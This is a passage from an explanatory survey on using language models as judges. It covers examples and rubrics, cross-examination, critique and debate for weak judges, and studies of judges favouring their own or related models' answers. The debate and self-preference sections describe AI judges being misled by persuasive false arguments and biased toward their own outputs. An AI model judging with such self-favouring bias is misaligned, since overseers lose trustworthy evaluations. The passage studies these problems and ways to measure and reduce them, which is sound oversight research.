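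Examples should help most with such borders. Deng and colleagues did not test any, but Huynh and colleagues measured how much examples and a detailed rubric each helped on two sets of school essays. With both, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.638 on one set and 0.663 on the other. Replacing the detailed rubric with a general one lowered these scores to 0.561 and 0.543. Removing the three examples instead lowered them to 0.508 and 0.503, so the examples helped slightly more than the detailed rubric.

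### The human work behind each

Tokens are often the smaller part of the cost. A developer needs a pool of graded answers from which to pick one low, one middle and one high example. At the illustrative $5 per human judgment, grading 100 answers costs $500, which is 5 cents per verdict over 10,000 verdicts or 0.05 cents over a million. The $2,000 rubric from the earlier example costs 20 cents per verdict over 10,000 verdicts or 0.2 cents over a million. If the graded answers already exist, as they do at an exam board, the examples are almost free.

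The cost of reference answers works differently, because each question needs its own. If an expert charges $5 to write one and the judge uses it once, a gain of 6.2 points pays for itself only when a wrong verdict costs more than $80. If 1,000 students answer the same question, the reference costs half a cent per verdict and the threshold falls to 8 cents. On live traffic, where nearly every question is new, only a model can write the references at a reasonable price, and a wrong reference can mislead the judge.

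Examples are the best choice when experienced graders can recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one, as with essays and interviews, and graded answers are already available. Three examples that span the scale are a sensible start. When the verdict depends on a policy, a rubric works better and uses fewer tokens. When many answers share a question with one correct solution, a reference answer should be the first choice. With the strongest current judges, examples should be tested before use, because even examples with correct verdicts made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate.

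## Cross-examination, critique and debate

A rubric or a reference answer has to exist before the judge can use it. When a question is new and nobody has written either, a developer can have a model probe the answer and pass what it finds to the judge. There are three ways to do this. Take the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera (the god is Hymenaeus, and Hera is the goddess):

- Cross-examination: an examiner questions the model that made the claim, for example about who Zeus married, and looks for replies that contradict it.
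- Independent critique: a critic reads the claim once and writes whether it agrees and why. The judge then reads the claim and the critique.
- Debate: two models argue about the claim for several rounds, each responding to the other, and the judge reads the transcript.

A second judge that only votes does not cross-examine, critique or debate. It returns its own verdict and a program counts the votes, so the first judge gets nothing new to check. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, likewise excludes separate scores that a program only averages or counts, and includes a critique if a later assessment uses it.

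The word "debate" is also used loosely. In some systems, such as ChatEval, it means several judges discussing an answer. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes a system called DEBATE that adds a devil's advocate to the evaluation. Unlike an independent critic, a devil's advocate has to object even when the answer is right.

### Cross-examination, step by step

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) is based on an idea from the courtroom, that a model that makes a false claim will probably contradict it when questioned. The procedure has four steps.

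1. Claim. The model under examination, the examinee, answers a question in a full sentence, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera".
2. First questions. The examiner reads the claim and writes some questions, which the examinee answers one at a time. In this case, the first question was who the Greek god of marriage is, and the examinee replied "Hymenaeus".
3. Follow-ups. The examiner reads the replies and decides whether to ask more. Here it asked about the role of Hymenaeus. This step can repeat, up to a limit of five turns.
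4. Verdict. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives neither verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected.

One model can play both examiner and examinee, with a different prompt for each. Both roles then draw on the same knowledge, so any gain has to come from the questioning.

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: LAMA (facts with a blank to fill in), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real users' queries) and PopQA (facts about named people, places and works). Neither model saw a source text. The results are in terms of precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. F1 combines the two:

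F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) examining itself three times per claim, with the majority verdict deciding. The last column gives the better of two simpler checks, asking "Are you sure?" and inviting the model to reply "I don't know" (all figures in %):

| Benchmark | Claims that were correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the better simple check |
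|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 56.2 |
| Natural Questions | 53.3 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| PopQA | 45.6 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 65.2 |

On LAMA, cross-examination makes less than half as many errors as asking "Are you sure?". Of 1,000 claims, about 191 are false. Asking "Are you sure?" catches about 48 of them and wrongly rejects 10 correct claims, for about 153 errors in total. Cross-examination catches about 145 and wrongly rejects 22, for about 69 errors.

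Some of the gain comes from repetition. With GPT-3 in both roles, a single examination reached an F1 of 68.5% to 74.1%, and a majority vote over three examinations reached 76.4% to 79.3%. Cohen and colleagues also report a large drop when they removed the follow-up questions, but they compare that version with the majority vote. The version without follow-ups scored only 0.2 to 3.9 points below a single examination. If it also ran only once, as those scores suggest, the follow-ups added little.

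In another test, the models invented false answers on request, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT, as a single examiner, rejected 84% to 98% of them. A model asked to lie may well be able to give the correct answer when questioned, so these errors are easier to catch than mistakes a model makes on its own.

### Consistent falsehoods and badly defended truths

The premise fails when a model's mistakes are consistent with one another. In one examination, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked for the number of vertices, it repeated "eight" and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each, so both answers were wrong, but they were consistent because they both describe a cube.

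Further questions might not have exposed the mistake. Eight vertices with three edges each make 8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 12 edges, which is the correct number for an octahedron. The contradiction appears only if the examiner also asks about faces. An octahedron has eight, so vertices minus edges plus faces would be 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, but for any such solid it must be 2. The examiner has to think of that question and know the formula, and if it knows the formula, it could have worked out the number of vertices without cross-examination.

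An examiner can also reject a true claim if the examinee defends it badly. Suppose the examinee had correctly answered "six vertices" but still answered that three edges meet at each, which implies nine edges in total. If it then gave the correct total, 12, the examiner would find a contradiction and might reject the claim about vertices.

Both failures occurred in the 96 examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely. The examinee had given at least one wrong reply in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in 45% of those where it rejected a true one. The sample was chosen so that half of the examinations were failures, so these percentages help explain why the method fails but don't measure how often it does.

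Pressure from the examiner may add to the second problem. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tests this by giving a model believable arguments for a wrong answer over several rounds to see whether it abandons the correct one. A cross-examination prompt that assumes the claim is false, as the one for GPT-3 did, could push an examinee the same way.

Later methods often keep the consistency check but replace the interview with something simpler:

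- Semantic entropy asks one question several times and has a second model group the replies by meaning. Widely scattered replies suggest a guess. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* reports that it told correct answers from incorrect ones about 10% more accurately than asking a model to check its own work. It targets arbitrary errors, not those a model learned from faulty training data, so it has the same blind spot for consistent falsehoods.
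- InterrogateLLM works backwards and asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer. *CHORD* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.
- *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) varies the original request, for example by splitting it into smaller ones, and has a judge compare each passage of the response with other responses. A different model may not share the first one's false beliefs, which gives this approach a better chance against consistent falsehoods.

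The evidence for the full interview still comes mainly from 2023 models. Newer models know more and contradict themselves less. Their remaining contradictions could therefore be a stronger sign of a false claim, or most of their remaining falsehoods could be consistent and so harder for cross-examination to catch.

### One critique, and a judge that checks it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critique. A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which saw the full problem and solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, checked by hidden tests, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the whole output grid has to match.

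They measured macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Like kappa, it penalises a judge that favours one verdict. The earlier judge, which accepts all 100 answers when 80 are correct, has F1 scores of 0.89 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

The table compares full debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed. It also compares a single critique with showing the judge only the solution. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

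| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems | Full debate against self-defence | One critique against solution alone | Judge checked for itself, solution alone → one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 points | +18.5 points | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
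| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7 points. On the last two pairings, neither debate nor critique had a measurable effect.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check what the critic writes instead of summarising it. Neither condition held for the last two pairings. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough.

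*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only sums below *n*. On its own, the judge checked the program against the supplied samples and accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program fails (three nodes with a sum of 3, where the minimum is 5). The judge worked through this input and changed its verdict.

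In the second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. For the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's first statement. More text from the proposer's side was not a substitute for the critic. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second proposer that defended its own solution left macro-F1 about the same for one pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points for another.

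Compared with self-defence, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points on the successful pairings, while false rejections stayed about the same. The effect of adding a single critique to the solution varied by judge. Qwen3.5 35B's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 35 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and its acceptance rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

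Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions failed together, in weaker judges, so either condition or a general lack of ability could be the cause. The puzzle results are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of a critique on Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about 4 to 24 points. On the two unsuccessful pairings, the tests could have missed a 3 to 5 point gain from debate.

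### A critic or a better judge

Part of the 18.5-point gain for Qwen3.5 came from a poor baseline. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical, which led it to reject correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging with a simpler prompt and with the 122B model as judge:

| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | With one critique |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, sceptical prompt | 0.661 | 0.846 |
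| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| 122B, sceptical prompt | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.846 |

Rewriting the prompt cost nothing and recovered almost half of the gain for the 35B judge. The same rewrite made gpt-oss 20B worse, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable, so the prompt needs testing with each judge.

Using the 122B model as the judge recovered three-quarters of the gain with a single call. Adding the critique still helped by about 5 points. But the judges that benefited from a critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would have been about as good a verdict as the judge's, without the extra call.

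Elasky and colleagues use the weaker judge because they study oversight, in which the judge represents a supervisor that people trust more than the stronger model. A developer who only wants accurate verdicts doesn't have this reason to use a weaker judge.

### Whether the judge can see the evidence

The best-known early result in favour of debate comes from a test in which the judge lacked the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two debaters who could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool showed the judge which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

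Model judges answering questions about a story they could not read chose the right answer 48% of the time without help, 54% after hearing a single advocate, and 76% after a debate. A judge that could read the story reached 92.5%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single advocate was.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. When only the debaters could read an article, every judge model except the weakest did better with debate than alone. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate for every model.

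The results were weaker on tasks such as maths and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and hurt the small Gemma 7B. It also hurt Gemini Pro 1.5, which judged debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and Elasky and colleagues found the same two years later.

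Much of the early gain therefore came from giving the judge information it lacked. A developer who has the source document can put it in the judge's prompt, which is cheaper and more accurate than debate. Debate is worth considering when that isn't possible, for instance because the document is confidential or too long for the judge.

The results of Elasky and colleagues don't contradict this. Their judges could see everything, but a critic that finds a failing input still points out something the judge had missed, and the judge can verify it from what it already sees.

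### Where debate lowered accuracy

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, before and after a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy changed as follows:

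| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |

Only Gemma's fall and GPT-5.2's rise are statistically significant. Gemma did no better than chance after reading the two cases. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but by design about half of them began with a false belief about the topic, which left them more room to improve.

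Two features of this test probably explain why it went worse than the one with code. First, one debater always had to defend the false statement, so the judge read a skilled case for the wrong answer every time, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a correct solution. Second, a judge can run a failing input through a program, but it often can't check a factual claim, such as one about the history of supersonic aircraft. Reasoning traces on factual questions have the same problem.

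A critic can introduce bias too. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) paired judges with critics and found that bias rose sharply after the first round of debate and that later rounds did not undo the rise. In another study, the first critique also brought most of the benefit, so a developer who uses one should repeat the order-swap and padding tests with the critique in place.

When the debaters are judges, they may also agree too readily. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate erases disagreement that a user could have taken as a sign of a doubtful verdict. Results for debates with a separate judge are also mixed. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a strong judge raised the accuracy of debates between smaller models, but the gain depended on the models and how many took part.

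Faulty labels can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako measured false acceptance rates of 90% with debate and 30% with the solution alone. They traced the difference to flaws in the tasks. One task asked for a value for each date in a range, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them, which was scored as an error. An audit, in which a model made the first pass, flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

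### The same money without a debate

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using more computation to check 300 factual claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. In the most elaborate, the Tribunal, one model looks for evidence on the claim and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the models' quotations are genuine, an auditor decides what each quotation shows, and the program then derives the verdict.

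A single judge with nine billion parameters was right on 186 claims. The Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164, because it gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the judge's otherwise gave 195 correct answers. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the judge, with the evidence in a different order each time, gave 196 and used a similar amount of compute.

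The Tribunal leaves a record of checked quotations that a person can review, but five repeated calls did just as well on the verdict and are much easier to build. In an earlier version, where models could search for evidence, the Tribunal made 12 to 13 times as many calls as the judge and got three fewer claims right in each of two sets of 100.

### Calls, tokens and what to try first

This cost comparison is for judging one answer, based on the earlier call to the strong judge, which had 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens. It assumes that every model has the same prices as that judge, and that each call includes the original 600 tokens and everything written so far. It also assumes 200 tokens for a critique or a debater's turn, about the 150 words that Khan and colleagues allowed, 20 for a cross-examination question, and 50 for a reply.

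| Procedure | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1 | 600 | 30 | 0.16 |
| One critique, then the judge | 2 | 1,400 | 230 | 0.56 |
| Five verdicts and a vote | 5 | 3,000 | 150 | 0.78 |
| Debate over three rounds | 7 | 7,800 | 1,230 | 3.04 |
| One cross-examination | 14 | 12,530 | 523 | 3.13 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 42 | 37,590 | 1,569 | 9.40 |

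The debate has six turns and one verdict. Judging it a second time with the sides swapped, as Khan and colleagues did, would add 0.4 cents. Their debaters also wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. That makes 96 arguments per debate, which would cost 23 cents in output alone.

The cross-examination has seven questions, the average when ChatGPT examined itself. The examinee answers each question in a separate call. The examiner makes one call for its first five questions, five to request and decide on follow-ups, and one for the verdict. Repeated input accounts for four-fifths of the cost, so prompt caching could lower it considerably.

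Cohen and colleagues cross-examined one claim at a time, so an answer with ten separate facts would need ten interviews, or about 31 cents, while one critique can cover the whole answer. Models that reason before replying also cost more per call. With 500 tokens of reasoning per call, the critique costs 1.8 cents, the debate 7.2 and the cross-examination 11.5.

A buyer should try one independent critique first. It adds 0.4 cents per verdict, so if it raises accuracy by 5 points, it pays for itself once a wrong verdict costs more than 8 cents. The remaining rounds of a debate would add another 2.5 cents for no measurable gain. The critic should be free to agree, and the judge's prompt should include an instruction to test each objection against the answer.

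Before adopting critique, a developer can use a labelled sample to test whether it is likely to work. The developer runs the judge alone, records the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as if it were a verdict, and then runs the judge with the critique. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge alone, the critique has little to add. If the critic is more accurate, and the judge with the critique does no better than the critic, the critic can replace the judge. Reading a few dozen of the judge's explanations will show whether it checks the objections or just repeats them.

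The critic's confidence is a poor substitute for this test. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that models gave to their own words to detect serious flaws in the models' arguments about essay grades. The method scored 0.80 for the model that made the original case but only 0.63 for its critic, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Cross-examination is worth testing on short factual claims when there is no source to check them against and the model that made them can still be questioned. Even then, the first alternative to try is a judge that can look up the fact, because cross-examination often misses a false claim that the model repeats consistently, and a search can expose it.

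## Third-party judges and preference for one's own model family

In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a second copy of the model that wrote the solution. A copy probably has the same gaps in knowledge as the original, and it may also favour a solution that resembles what it would have written. Replacing it with a third-party judge addresses the favouritism but helps less with the knowledge gaps, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

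### Degrees of independence

A judge can be more or less independent of the model it grades. The options below run from the least independent to the most:

| Who judges | What this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same family (gpt-oss-120B judging GPT-5) | The judge's preference for its own exact output | Family preference |
| Another family from the same developer (Google's Gemma judging Google's Gemini) | Part of the preference for a familiar style | Shared training data, and the developer's interest in a good result |
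| A model from another developer (Claude judging GPT-5) | Most of the shared training | Indirect ties through training data, and the developer's control over the test |
| An outside organisation that designs and runs the test | The developer's control over the questions, the judge and what gets published | The bias of whichever judge the organisation uses |

A developer that tests its own product can choose easy questions or leave out bad results, whichever judge model it uses. An outside organisation has less reason to do this, but its results are still subject to family preference if it picks a judge from the developer's model family.

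### Earned and unearned preference

A judge that usually picks its own answers may do so because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this preference is justified. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers.

Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer in 55% of the comparisons on competition maths. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. The harm was therefore confined to the few questions the judge had got wrong, where a user most needs a judge to catch the error.

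Even the 86% figure doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong solution no matter which model wrote it. Open-ended questions have no answer key to show which preferences are justified. Researchers have dealt with these problems by changing the judge while keeping the answers fixed, or by changing the author while keeping the judge fixed.

### Same answers, different judges

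In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, on 194 open-ended prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference.

An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. Every win for one family is a loss for another, so each judge's support averages 0.5 across the four families.

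A simple way to check for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge appears heavily biased, since it gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge appears unbiased, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

This comparison mixes bias with quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four, so any competent judge would have supported them more, while Yi's were the weakest. The fix is to ask how much support the same answers received from the other families' judges:

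| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The two judges are equally biased. The Yi judge looked neutral because it raised the scores of Yi's weak answers to about average.

Across all four families, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A 6.7-point difference is enough to matter on a leaderboard. In a snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking of chatbots, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours were smaller than that, although the two scales aren't strictly the same.

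To check whether answer quality could still explain the effect, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their statistical model. The family effect did not shrink, but the two human graders agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, since it falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. But the judges reversed themselves on 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any preference on that pair.

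Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability the judge assigned to the tokens in each answer. Tokens in answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable as those in other answers. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't show that predictable text causes the favouritism, since better answers may also be easier to predict.

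### Same judge, different authors

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make the case that most reported self-preference is something else. They start with questions the judge itself answered wrongly, and have it choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again:

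self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so only the difference of 19 points counts as self-preference. The small Llama 3.2 3B was poor at the questions but wasn't biased towards itself. It favoured its own wrong answers 19% of the time and other models' 31% of the time.

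Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained, and about half of the tests were still statistically significant. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), the best-known early study and one of the four, had reported that models favour their own news summaries. With the control, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more often than its own. GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, labelled which summaries were inferior, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the results on questions with an answer key.

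The 10.4% average makes strong judges look safer than they are. A model that disfavours itself counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the models that favour themselves. On MMLU, the share of measured bias that remained after the control rose steadily with size among the Qwen 2.5 models, from 5% for the smallest to 31% for the largest, and was 36% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures are more relevant than the average to most people choosing a judge, because they usually pick the largest model they can afford.

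A newer study found a much bigger effect in one strong judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether answers met yes/no criteria that a program could check. They report a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge accepts ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as "use no commas", most judges were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to predict whether code would pass each hidden test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. It was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. GPT-5 could have both a high ratio and high accuracy because it rarely accepted other models' failures. For example, a judge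 that accepts 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20 but makes few mistakes overall.

GPT-5's own failures could also be subtler than those of weaker models and so harder for any judge to detect. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 accepted none of its own failures. Roytburg and colleagues use a stricter control that matches wrong answers question by question, but most of their judges date from 2024. Nobody has yet applied that control to GPT-5's verdicts on code.

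Using a different judge from the same model family offers little protection against self-preference. When gpt-oss-120B judged code by GPT-5, it accepted failing code nine times as often as it did for unrelated models, compared with six times as often for its own code.

Pombal and colleagues also tested explanations for the bias on nine open models. When they compared only highly predictable text, judges still accepted their own failed code on LiveCodeBench about 1.5 times as often as other models' failed code, so familiar wording can't be the whole explanation. Recognition mattered more, with a ratio of 1.9 for code the judge identified as its own when asked and 0.7 for its own code that it did not recognise.

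### Hiding the names

If recognition matters, removing model names from the prompt might seem a cheap remedy. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this in medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. The measure of bias keeps the answer fixed:

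rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own model

Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by 2.94 places, GPT-5.6 Terra by 2.22, and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32, the smallest effect. Qwen ranked its own answers above only 19% of competing answers, so a simple count of wins would not have shown its bias.

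Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names visible. The bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias, which may even have been slightly smaller when judges could see which answer was theirs. The judges are responding to something in the text itself. Removing the grading criteria from the prompt made no real difference either; the bias was 1.26 places.

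GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did. But it scored the competing answers even more strictly, so it still ranked its own above 94% of them. Comparing only raw scores would have made Terra look biased against itself.

The main weakness of the study is that doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a judge might be ranking its own answer highly for a clinical merit that the other seven overlooked. Part of the 1.22-place difference also arises because each of the other judges moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. Some of the effect may also reflect a consistent preference, since a model that favors detailed sourcing will write well-sourced answers and then rank them highly. Whatever the cause, the winner depends on which model judges, which is a problem for someone choosing a medical chatbot.

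### Reducing the bias without replacing the judge

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. The test used pairs of answers that two other judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. The paper measured how often a model chose its own answer regardless of which was shown first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer when both were by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%.

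These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges that decided which answers were equally good. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would look biased against itself whenever it disagreed with them. Still, Pombal and colleagues found other judges that were stricter with their own output, including both Llama models on medical conversations. A developer should therefore measure the bias of the judge they plan to use before paying to remove that bias.

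Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias in four models that favoured themselves. Their new prompt had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average drop for the other three must have been much smaller. The prompt needs more output tokens and leaves about two-thirds of the bias, but it can help users who can't change the judge.

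Chain-of-thought reduces self-preference less dependably. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found no consistent benefit, and self-preference increased for Qwen models. On IFEval, letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. Reasoning can be worth using for accuracy, but it doesn't reliably make a judge impartial.

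### Preference leakage

A judge from another developer may still be connected to the model it evaluates, because developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one. If the judge or another model in its family wrote that text, the judge may favour the new model for writing in a similar way. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name.

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, called a "student", on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives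 that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The final score averages this percentage over both judges.

The closer the judge was to the teacher, the higher the score:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained from the judge or on its output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
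| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

Distance may not explain the whole drop, because the judges in the last row were also weaker, and a judge that can't tell the students apart has little chance to favour one. Leakage also doesn't always occur, as the scores between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero.

The judges could not tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier trained to identify them was right 82% of the time. The bias from leakage grew in proportion to the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. Most developers don't publish their training data, so users often can't find out whether a judge and an evaluated model are related in this way.

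The remedies target the style that students copy. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals. Prompting GPT-4 to be fair didn't help (18.3 points), but adjusting its verdicts using held-out examples reduced the gap to 7.3. The adjustment requires enough examples to estimate the bias, and a new estimate when either model changes.

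### Outside organisations

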